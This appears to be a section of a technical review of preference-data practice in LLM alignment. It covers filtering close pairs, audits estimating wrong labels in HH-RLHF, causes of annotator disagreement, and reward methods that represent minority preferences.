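Meta had grades from human annotators, and it changed how it used them between two generations of models. For Llama 2, it trained reward models on pairs of all four grades. The helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 81% of the held-out pairs they had graded "significantly better", 68% of those graded "better", 61% of "slightly better" and 55% of "negligibly better or unsure". Even a perfect model would reach only 55% on that last group if the gap in reward between the two answers were 0.2.

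For Llama 2, Meta tried graded margins, which raised accuracy on the clearest pairs by less than two points and slightly lowered it on the closest ones. Meta dropped the margins for Llama 3 because they helped less as the data grew.

Besides leaving out the two weaker grades, the Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar answers, both for the reward model and for DPO. It added a small supervised term to the DPO loss to keep the winning answer's probability from falling. It also masked formatting tokens that appear in both answers, because DPO would otherwise push their probability up and down at once. So Meta treated close pairs as a problem partly with the data and partly with DPO.

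Other developers create pairs with a wide gap in quality from the start. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's team had the model write several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst for DPO. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Its developers reasoned that the difference between two answers matters more for preference training than the quality of either one.

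These recipes need few resources and reduce the risk of a flipped label. But the best and worst of many answers usually differ in every respect, so such pairs contain little evidence about trade-offs. A model trained only on these pairs has to learn about trade-offs from other sources, such as supervised examples or written principles.

### What a chat benchmark can miss

Most of the evidence for dropping close pairs consists of win rates on general chat prompts, with a language model as judge. These tests measure overall quality well enough to rank training methods, but they can easily miss the loss of a single distinction. Suppose the distinction matters on 2% of prompts, or 16 of the 805 in AlpacaEval 2. If the model now wins a quarter of those comparisons instead of half, its overall win rate falls by half a point, which is less than the standard errors of 0.7 to 1.8 points that Pang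 and colleagues report for their Llama-3-8B models.

The judge may also miss slight human preferences between answers. If so, it would give the same score to a model that has lost those preferences as to one that has kept them.

Qi and colleagues' reward model, trained on selected pairs from the Skywork data, had an overall score only about two points from that of the model trained on the full dataset, but the two differed more on specific tests. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, which test subtle differences between answers, the model trained on selected pairs scored 77.9%, compared with 68.9% for the full-dataset model. On reasoning, it scored 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the full-dataset model.

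Filtering may also have limited the gains from DPO in Pang and colleagues' experiments. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, DPO on all of UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B from 42.9% to 53.1%. Selective DPO, which drops the hardest half, raised it only to 46.0%, though the two models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were within about a point of each other. MixDPO, which kept the close pairs for supervised fine-tuning, reached 52.1%. With Llama-3-8B, however, Selective DPO scored 53.9% and DPO 53.5%, so filtering does not always reduce the gain.

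## Audits of how many preference labels are wrong

The best-known figures of 20 to 40% for noise in preference data measure either how often two people disagree or how often a model contradicts a label. Papers often present such figures as the share of labels that are wrong, which would give developers good reason to discount many pairs if it were true. For example, Fujisawa and colleagues cite earlier work for over 25% "inconsistent feedback" in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and soon afterwards write that preference datasets may contain over 20% "noisy labels".

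### What agreement between people can show

In 2022, Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI reported 72.6% agreement among the labellers for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites similar numbers from earlier work, 76% for summaries and 73% for instruction tasks. These figures imply disagreement of 24 to 37%, which covers most of the range.

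Two people can disagree without either making a mistake. If each independently chooses answer A with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If two annotators each have an independent 75% chance of preferring the same response, they agree with probability 0.5625 + 0.0625, or 62.5%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.1 between the two responses' scores. Flawless annotators would therefore be expected to produce Anthropic's 63% agreement if the typical pair had a gap of about that size. The same figure would arise if people always agreed on 26% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 74%.

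The formula also applies to mistakes. If every pair has one right answer and each person independently picks the wrong one at the same rate, 63% agreement implies that about 25% of labels are wrong. If the researchers are instead always right, every disagreement is a crowd worker's mistake, so 37% of the crowd workers' labels are wrong.

| Agreement | Gap that explains it with no mistakes | Error rate if both sides err equally | Error rate if one side is always right |
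|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.1 | 25% | 37% |
| 72.6% | 1.6 | 16% | 27% |
| 77% | 1.9 | 13% | 23% |

An agreement rate alone gives no reason to prefer one of these columns to another, even after correcting for chance. The correction does show how weak agreement can be. Zhang and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement of 0.27 and 0.39 for their two datasets, where 1 is perfect.

Researchers are an imperfect standard because they disagree too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which people compared four answers at a time. Labellers matched the researchers 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task, but the researchers matched one another only about 60% of the time. A later project reached the 77% in the table through detailed instructions, open communication and regular feedback. Such training brings labellers closer to the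 researchers' standard, which can remove careless mistakes but can also replace preferences that the labellers really held.

### Models that contradict the labels they learned from

Several estimates put the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF at about 25%, but they aren't fully independent because they share a method. Researchers train a model on the labels and count the labels that differ from its predictions, as Wang and colleagues at Fudan University did with ten reward models.

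Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (*RLTHF*, 2025) used this approach to prepare their data. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it contradicted, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. They then used DPO to train a three-billion-parameter model on the data before and after the reversals, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's answers with those the model gave before DPO. Reversing the labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so only the gain on HH-RLHF is clear.

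Xu and colleagues at Microsoft conclude that reversing labels corrected more of them than it made wrong. That may be right, but as with the Fudan ranking, reversal could also help if every label reflected the annotator's real preference, provided that the judge's preferences match the majority's.

The reversed labels also affect the main claim for their method, that it matches full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the effort. GPT-4o labels every pair, a reward model trained on those labels flags likely mistakes, and people correct only the flagged pairs. The resulting model won 58.1% of its dialogue comparisons, against 55.7% for one trained entirely on "human" labels. However, the human labels in both cases came from the dataset with the reversed labels. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can, with little human effort, reproduce human labels that a reward model has edited, which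 is a weaker result than reproducing people's own choices.

Fujisawa and colleagues trained Phi-2 on the unaltered dialogues with Hölder-DPO. Their formula for the contamination rate gave about 25%, the highest rate among the three datasets they examined. The method flagged the quarter of labels to which the trained model assigned the lowest likelihood.

This estimate can also come from people who sincerely preferred the less popular answer, because Hölder-DPO at its default setting pushes the model towards certainty about the majority's answer. If the model became fully certain, the formula would count every minority label as flipped. If every pair had a gap of 1.1, it would count 25% of the labels as flipped even if none were mistakes. The estimate could also be too low, as it was for the film reviews with 40% of labels flipped.

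Two of the flagged pairs show that whether a label counts as wrong depends on the standard used. In one, the user asks how to snort cocaine, and in the other, where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's things. Both answers in each pair go along with the request. Fujisawa and colleagues count the labels as flipped because the annotator rejected the slightly more informative answer, which they consider more helpful. An annotator who cared about harm would have had good reason to make the same choice.

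When the researchers removed the flagged pairs and retrained, win rates rose for every loss they tested. Plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. These results are good evidence that the flagged pairs were poor training material for a helpful and harmless assistant. They are weaker evidence that the labels were wrong, because removing pairs in which both answers are harmful could help even if every label were correct.

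### The 39% figure for HH-RLHF

The highest recent estimate comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a program that flags an example when a classifier confidently predicts a different label. It flagged 39.0% of the samples in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, whose comparisons are drawn from Reddit votes. It flagged only 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

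The HH-RLHF figure probably refers to single answers rather than pairs. The study counts 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the training set, and it treats reward modelling as scoring one answer at a time. So the classifier apparently had to label each answer as preferred or rejected without seeing the other one. This is much harder than comparing the two, and often impossible, because a good answer can lose to a better one.

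Suppose the two answers to each prompt are independent draws from the same distribution of quality, and the better one always wins. In a quarter of the pairs, both answers are above the median, so a good answer is labeled "loser". In another quarter, both are below it, so a poor answer is labeled "winner". A classifier that correctly sorted every answer as above or below the median would disagree with one of the two labels in each of these pairs. It would therefore disagree with 25% of all labels, even though every comparison was right. The share would be higher if some prompts tended to get two good answers and others two bad ones.

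This would also explain why the other three datasets appear to have so few wrong labels. They grade each answer separately, and a grade can be right or wrong regardless of how the answer compares with another answer.

Pan and colleagues' method drops answers whose labels clash with those of similar answers, and it uses Cleanlab's estimate to decide how many to drop. It would discard 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF, but they did not clean that dataset or retrain a model on it. They tested the method only on the three datasets with low estimates, after flipping some of the labels themselves.

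Held-out accuracy offers a rough check on any such figure. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on HH-RLHF with ordinary DPO, and it agreed with 68.5% of 8,535 held-out labels. If 39% of those labels were random mistakes, even a perfect model could agree with only 61%. Random mistakes and honest votes for the less popular answer can therefore together make up at most about 32% of the labels. The check does not rule out systematic mistakes, which a model can learn to predict.

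### Google's audit of HH-RLHF

Song and colleagues, a team at Google, looked for labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. For each pair, they found the 15 prompts closest in meaning. They then showed Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that had not yet gone through their DPO training, the conversation with both answers and measured the probability it gave to the human's choice. They measured it again after showing the model one neighbouring pair with its label, and calculated

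shift = log P(human's choice, given the neighbour) − log P(human's choice).

The audit averages the shift over the 15 neighbours and standardises it against those neighbours' averages. It flags the pairs at both extremes, about 5.3% of the data. At the negative extreme, the neighbours lower the typical probability of the human's choice from about 17% to 4%. At the positive extreme, the model initially gives the choice a very low probability, and the neighbours raise it only part of the way.

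Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged each flagged pair alongside the neighbour that had lowered the probability most. Its instructions were to report an error only if a label was objectively wrong, not if the choice was a "toss-up" based on subjective preference. This should exclude near-ties if Gemini recognises them.

On the test set, Gemini marked the label wrong in 31.5% of flagged pairs and 18.4% of random ones. On the training set, it did so in 32.4% of about 8,500 flagged pairs and 14.9% of 1,490 random ones. The random pairs give a better estimate of how many labels are wrong overall, and both of their rates are well below 25%. If 14.9% of all training labels are wrong by Gemini's standard, the filter caught only about 12% of those errors.

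Some of the confirmed errors are hard to defend. In one test pair, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The annotator chose an answer that suggests trying it out first over one that recommends a bus or a taxi. Other categories depend more on taste. The audit counts an annotator as wrong for preferring a "preachy" answer, or for preferring an answer with unnecessary clarifying questions to a direct one. Gemini's guidelines also put harmlessness above helpfulness, so an annotator who sincerely weighed them the other way could be counted as wrong.

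To check Gemini's verdicts, the researchers also gave the 450 flagged test pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. All three models agreed on only 48% of the pairs. Gemini found errors in 38% of cases, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%, counting a fault in either the flagged pair or its neighbour. If the models had judged independently at those rates, all three would have agreed on about 33% of pairs by chance, so 48% is modestly better than chance. Gemini had confirmed 191 faulty test labels, including some on neighbours, but all three models agreed on only 38 of them.

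Song and colleagues offer two further kinds of evidence that the errors are real. First, three language models were asked which answer was better. They disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all test pairs, 73–83% of those that Gemini called errors and 87–95% of those that all three arbitrators called errors. But these models may share the arbitrators' preferences, as the researchers acknowledge. The second kind of evidence comes from DPO training, after which the model's ranking matched the label on only 41% of the confirmed errors, compared with 71% of a clean sample. Early in training, 56.7% of the errors opposed the direction in which training was about to move the model, compared with 37.0% of the clean sample. These labels clearly conflict with the rest of the data, as sincere minority votes also would.

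The researchers also applied a version of the method to HelpSteer2, where annotators grade answers from 0 to 4. They compared top-graded answers with similar answers that had low grades, and Gemini confirmed an inconsistency in 18 of 70 flagged cases and 4 of 70 random ones. In one case, two answers to students looking for literature on road reporting both appeared to invent their sources, but one received a 4 and the other a 1. Anyone can look up whether a cited article exists, so this error does not depend on the annotators' preferences.

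### What retraining on the repaired labels achieved

Song and colleagues trained the same model from scratch on several versions of HH-RLHF. For the "repaired" version, they reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs from cases where Gemini had found both labels at fault. For another version, they deleted nearly all flagged pairs without consulting Gemini. The table shows how often each model agreed with the test labels, before and after Gemini's corrections to the test set.

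| Training data | Pairs | Original test labels | Repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.18% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 68.76% | 69.57% |
| Flagged pairs deleted, no arbitration | 152,146 | 68.79% | 69.71% |
| Repaired, main run | 159,516 | 68.96% | 69.77% |
| Repaired, other run | 159,516 | 68.55% | 69.48% |

The main run gained 0.5 to 0.6 points over training on the unaltered data. The other run, which used an earlier version of the training software, gained only 0.1 to 0.3. In a further test, the researchers continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds for each dataset, and the average gain on the repaired test set was 0.15 points. A small gain is unsurprising because the repair changes only 2.4% of the pairs, but it is too small to settle whether the original labels were mistakes.

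The gain was larger on the 142 test pairs whose labels the researchers had reversed. On those pairs, the five runs trained on repaired labels averaged 71.9%, and the five trained on unaltered labels averaged 68.3%. Every run in the first group scored higher than every run in the second. Because Gemini chose the corrected labels in both the training and the test data, this mainly shows that its corrections are consistent enough for a model to learn.

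### Why the audit spares rare prompts

A filter based on neighbours can go wrong when a prompt has no real neighbours. The 15 closest prompts may then be about something else, and a large shift in probability may reflect the change of topic instead of a bad label. Song and colleagues therefore give each prompt a "one-of-a-kind" score:

score = 1 − (number of prompts that list it as a neighbour) / (number of neighbours it lists).

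Each prompt lists 15 neighbours, but other prompts may not list it in return. A prompt scores 0 if 15 others list it. The researchers never delete a pair whose prompt scores above 0.9, meaning that at most one other prompt lists it. This rule protects 2,409 training pairs, about 1.5% of the data, of which only 39 were confirmed errors. The researchers can still reverse labels on protected prompts, and they reversed 34.

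The rule preserves unusual topics with very little downside, but it doesn't protect unusual opinions on common topics. Suppose a hundred similar prompts are about relationship advice, and a few annotators prefer blunter answers than the rest do. Their pairs will have plenty of close neighbours, nearly all labelled with the opposite preference. The audit is then likely to flag the minority's labels, and the exemption will not apply.

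### What would show that a label is an error

Song and colleagues collected no new human judgments for their audit. A small comparison in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) suggests how much the choice of human judges would matter. Two groups labelled the same 209 pairs and could call the answers equally good. One group was highly educated staff with several rounds of specialised training, and the other was annotators hired from the general public. The trained group agreed with GPT-4 on 64% of the pairs and the public group on 44%. The trained annotators may have made fewer mistakes, or they may have learned a standard closer to GPT-4's. An audit that used either group to correct the other's labels would count many disagreements as errors without showing which explanation is right.

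Auditors can check some labels against facts, such as a preference for a response with an invented citation. They can check others against written guidelines, if the annotators had the same guidelines when they chose. A label that breaks the developer's rules is an error for the developer's purposes even if the annotator meant it. For all other labels, the standard is the annotator's own considered choice, so the most direct test is to ask the same annotator again.

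A convincing audit would start with a random sample, because flagged pairs cannot show how common errors are in the rest of the data. About 900 pairs would be enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within two percentage points. The original annotators would judge each pair again after a delay, with the answers in a different order and an option to call a tie. Those who changed their minds would see both choices and say which one they stood by. New annotators could help identify the close calls. If a pair were a true near-tie, ten new annotators would all choose against the label only about once in a thousand cases. Even a unanimous vote against the label would not prove a mistake, because the original annotator might hold a minority view and confirm it when asked.

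Some annotators may have no stable view to confirm. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores on similar prompts in two datasets of numerical preference scores, and counted differences of at least 15 points as conflicts. The median annotator's scores conflicted in more than half of the comparisons in PRISM and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be justified, because the prompts were similar but not identical. But when people keep changing their answers to the same pair and stand by neither, an audit should record the preference as unstable, because reversing the label would be no more accurate than keeping it.

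## What disagreement between annotators contains, and what is lost when it is discounted

Audits check for wrong labels, but annotators can also disagree because they want different things from an answer. To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues read pairs on which annotators disagreed and looked for the reason.

### Why annotators split

Their two datasets record every annotator's judgment. For MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could report a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs on a five-point scale. The researchers counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

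Annotators favoured opposite answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, so the study concerns contested pairs and offers little evidence about near-ties. Its definition of a contested pair is loose, however, because one significant preference against three slight ones is enough. Only the 11% and 15% mentioned earlier had significant preferences on both sides.

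The researchers developed ten categories of disagreement from 100 pairs per dataset, and three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
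| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The language model, not the annotators, made the errors in the last row, so some of the labels in that row may be sound. An annotator who overlooks an invented fact may produce a flipped label, but one who notices it and cares more about the rest of the answer does not.

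However, the researchers inferred these causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a careless click can look like a preference for brevity. The coders also agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.6). The study is good evidence that most disagreements could have a sensible explanation, but weaker evidence that the explanations it gives are correct.

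The original release of HelpSteer2 contained about 10,000 pairs and left out those with high disagreement between annotators, so some developers have trained without such pairs, perhaps unknowingly.

### Reward models and judges take sides

Training a reward model on majority or average labels leaves out the individual dissenting judgments. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on HelpSteer2 to predict the five-point scores. The score differences it predicted for contested pairs were closer to those for clear wins than to those for ties. The average difference was 1.57 points where no annotator opposed the majority, 1.34 where annotators had significant preferences on both sides, and 0.86 where most had called a tie.

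Even with every annotator's label kept, a Bradley-Terry model's score differences on MultiPref still did not separate contested pairs from agreed ones. Keeping the labels lowered the model's confidence overall, with the average falling from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties.

The researchers therefore built a reward model that predicts a range of opinion. Each answer gets a normal distribution of rewards with its own mean and variance. The difference between the two rewards then determines the verdict: a tie below 0.5, a slight preference from 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant one above that. Training matches the predicted shares of these verdicts to the annotators' votes. Suppose the average difference is zero on two pairs, but its standard deviation is 0.5 on one and 3 on the other. The model predicts:

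| Standard deviation | A significantly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (near-tie) | under 1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | under 1% |
| 3 (contested pair) | 31% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 31% |

An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a difference of zero, but the new model can in principle tell them apart.

In practice it does so only slightly better than chance. Given one pair on which annotators had significantly opposed preferences and one on which they agreed, it identified the contested pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A related model that predicts the share of annotators giving each score reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models scored 40% to 49%. The new model was just as accurate as they were at predicting which answer annotators preferred. But at these rates it would misclassify too many pairs for a developer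 to rely on it when removing data.

Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner on 76% of pairs where annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses, close to the 73% for pairs where they agreed on the better response. It did so on only 43% of pairs that annotators agreed were tied. When annotators disagreed over whether the model should comply, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge favoured the complying answer every time.

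Discounting the labels of annotators who wanted more refusals would therefore not lower a model's win rates with such judges, and might even raise them.

### Labels with no preference behind them

The argument so far assumes that a label expresses something the annotator wants. Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers should check this before deciding how to combine labels. They sort annotators' responses into four categories, each with its own remedy.

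- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording could change it. It carries some information, but developers should interpret it with caution and ask better questions.
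- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when annotators misread an answer or understand "helpful" in different ways. The remedy is to fix the instructions or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes. Developers should train on it, if necessary with methods that represent several groups.

Their main evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye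 West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

Of the 26 cases involving greetings or factual questions, 25 were non-attitudes. None of the other 18 cases, which involved opinions, values or tasks such as writing a story, were non-attitudes. In this sample, dropping the non-attitudes would remove almost nothing about people's values. But this result follows partly from the definitions, since the researchers classified greetings as content on which nobody could plausibly hold a stable preference. They also looked only at inconsistent scores, so 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

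Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer certain prompts. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The annotators as a group also rated the first version higher, at 80 points compared with 65 for the second, so they may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

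Scores like these are probably less stable than comparisons. Someone might give two answers 60 and 50 points one day and 90 and 80 the next, yet still prefer the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task than answering the survey questions on which much of their theory rests. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 do not test whether annotators would repeat their choices, so even a disagreement with a sensible explanation could be unstable.

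### Does filtering inconsistent annotators remove noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when inconsistent annotators are left out. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of the same annotator's ratings.

A value near 1 means that the theme did not affect how widely the ratings varied. Annotators below the median on this measure rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than annotators above it. Leaving out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" on 18.6% of prompts.

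The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency is a bias towards permissiveness rather than random noise. There is a reasonable case for filtering out inconsistent annotators. An annotator who clicks at random gives an average rating of about 50, which pulls down the ratings of dangerous prompts, and a safety team would want to remove that effect. The filter also would not obviously exclude a particular demographic group, since age, ethnicity, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency.

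But the formula can also penalise careful judgement. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from mild to severe. One annotator rates them 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, and another 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The variances are 14 and 800. If both annotators' ratings have an overall variance of 1,000, their inconsistency scores are 0.01 and 0.8. The second annotator may be the better judge, but the filter would remove that person first and keep the one who rates every prompt on a sensitive theme as almost equally harmful. This would also explain why "consistent" annotators appear stricter.

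The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of annotators can change what a model learns to treat as harmful, but not that the filtered verdicts are better, because there is no independent verdict to compare them with. In a simulation with panels of five, the consistent half of the annotators reversed the full group's verdict on 17 prompts, and the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. Splitting a group by any trait related to strictness should produce some reversals. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators this way would improve a reward model. Until someone tests that, their result is a stronger argument for measuring consistency on repeated prompts than for discarding inconsistent annotators.

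### What happens to a consistent minority

A minority of annotators may consistently disagree with the rest even when every label is a genuine preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Trained on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grants less often. This slightly improves its answers for the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

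Family income is an example of what the researchers call hidden context, meaning anything that influences a label but is not part of the reward model's input. The annotator's identity and the instruction they received are other examples.

Discounting the minority's labels makes matters worse, but ordinary training already does much of the damage. Suppose 80% of labels favour the answer without the grants. DPO then settles at a margin of log(80/20) = 1.39 for that answer. Because the margin is β times the change in the log odds, the odds change by a factor of exp(1.39/β). If the reference model gave the two answers equal chances, and only these two are possible, the results are as follows:

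| Split of labels | Minority's answer, β = 1 | Minority's answer, β = 0.1 | Minority's labels removed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 45% | 12% | approaches 0% |
| 60 to 40 | 40% | 1.7% | approaches 0% |
| 80 to 20 | 20% | about one in a million | approaches 0% |

With β = 1 the model reproduces the annotators' split. With the weaker penalty of β = 0.1, a 20% minority has almost no influence even if every label counts in full, so removing its labels changes very little in practice. But on a 55-to-45 pair with the same penalty, removing the minority's labels eliminates an answer that the model would otherwise give about one time in eight. Discounting therefore reduces the minority's influence most where the two sides are nearly equal in size.

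Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when training combines such groups, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, provided that data is unlimited and every pair of answers is compared equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that people choose it over the alternatives, and voting theorists have long studied the count as an election rule. It depends on how many people prefer an answer and not directly on how much they care.

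They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of an answer from comparisons alone. Suppose 80% of students are richer and each loses one unit of benefit from reading about the grants. If each poorer student gains 20 units, mentioning the grants brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. If each gains only two units, the average is −0.4. The labels split 80 to 20 against mentioning the grants in both cases, so they can't show whether doing so helps on average.

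Asking annotators to grade how strongly they prefer a response would supply some of the missing information. The richer students would mostly choose "slightly better" and the poorer ones "much better". A developer who dropped the slight preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3, would be left mostly with the poorer students' labels, and the model would learn to mention the grants. A developer who dropped labels that contradict the majority would get the opposite result. Discounting weak preferences can therefore protect a minority that cares strongly and would lose its influence if unpopular preferences were discounted instead. But it also gives more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, and the researchers note that catering to them can be risky.

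### Separate rewards for separate groups

If a single reward cannot serve everyone, developers could learn several. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward must differ from a group's own reward by at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D),

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the features that describe an answer. They call this and a related theorem about the trained language model an impossibility result. The limit rises as the group gets smaller, but only from 0.5 to 0.95 times ε/(4D) as its share falls from one half to one twentieth. How distinctive the group's preferences are matters more.

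In their experiment with film reviews, the majority wants positive reviews and hardly cares about length, while the minority wants short reviews and hardly cares about tone. A review can be both positive and short, but a small language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. The researchers instead start with several reward models, assign each piece of feedback to the model that explains it best, refit each model on the feedback assigned to it, and repeat. They then train the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off.

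This protects a small group as much as a large one, whether or not its labels are reliable. If the algorithm put careless annotators in a group of their own, the language model would have to satisfy them too, so we would still need to check whether each group's preferences are genuine. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating its annotators. Three groups of 20 prefer concise, detailed or technical answers, and their members are 80% to 85% consistent by design. This isolates the effect of averaging, but real annotators are not guaranteed to be that consistent.

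*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does the opposite of the filters in earlier sections. To train a reward model for a cultural minority, it keeps the pairs on which a general reward model contradicts the minority's label and drops the pairs on which they agree. The reasoning is that the pairs on which they agree show only what nearly everyone prefers.

This prioritizes distinctive preferences, but it also concentrates mistakes. Suppose minority annotators label 1,000 pairs and really differ from the general model on 200 of them, and 10% of their labels are flipped. The filter keeps 180 correct labels from those 200 pairs and 80 flipped ones from the other 800, so the share of flipped labels rises from 10% to 31%. A rule that discards contradicted labels would remove all 260, including all 180 correct labels that show how the minority differs.

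A model trained on all the labels may still fail to represent the minority. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that even methods designed for diversity can lose it if they end by selecting one target from several acceptable ones. Two studies of text classifiers suggest that this happens. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares three ways of training a classifier for hateful and offensive posts. On posts where annotators disagreed, about 70% of predictions matched the majority and 30% matched any minority annotator. Training on the full split of votes did not help. Learning each annotator's labels separately widened the gap, possibly because that method averages the predicted labels at the end, which restores the majority view.

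*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic comments, reports that the same two approaches had more effect on where predictions agreed with annotators than on how closely they agreed overall. Neither approach reliably identified the contested comments. The results come from classifiers rather than chatbots, but they cast doubt on the idea that a model will represent minority views if developers simply stop discarding them.

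### Weighting annotators instead of pairs

Some researchers would rather discount unreliable people than doubtful pairs. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, describe a method called RGPO. It assumes that every pair has a "true" preference for A, for B or for neither, and uses a statistical technique from 1979 to estimate it. For each annotator j, the method estimates

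C(t, k) = P(annotator j answers k when the true preference is t).

The method first estimates the true preferences from everyone's votes, then updates C by comparing each annotator's votes with those estimates. It repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. An annotator's reliability is their average chance of a correct answer across the three possibilities.

The method then weights the pairs. Let H be the entropy of the votes for A and B, weighted by reliability, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With the scaling constant at 1, the pair's loss is multiplied by

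½ [1 + tanh(1 − H)].

For a three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators, H is 0.97 and the weight is 0.51. A unanimous pair gets 0.88, so contested pairs keep more than half the weight of agreed ones. Removing the pairs that RGPO estimates to be ties has a larger effect. Simple voting produces ties in 12% of the pairs in each dataset, while RGPO estimates that 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 are ties, and drops them all. Some of these may be contested pairs, since Zhang and colleagues found many in both datasets.

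Because the method assumes one true preference, it can count a consistent dissenter's votes as support for the majority. Suppose an annotator votes for A on 80% of the pairs where the estimated truth is B, and on only 20% of those where it is A. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds in favour of B by four. Few annotators disagree that often. Someone who dissents only on refusals, for example, would only lose some influence, but on every topic, because the method has a single table C for each person. The researchers describe the true preference as a statistical summary, not the one correct answer, but the calculation still treats departures from it as errors.

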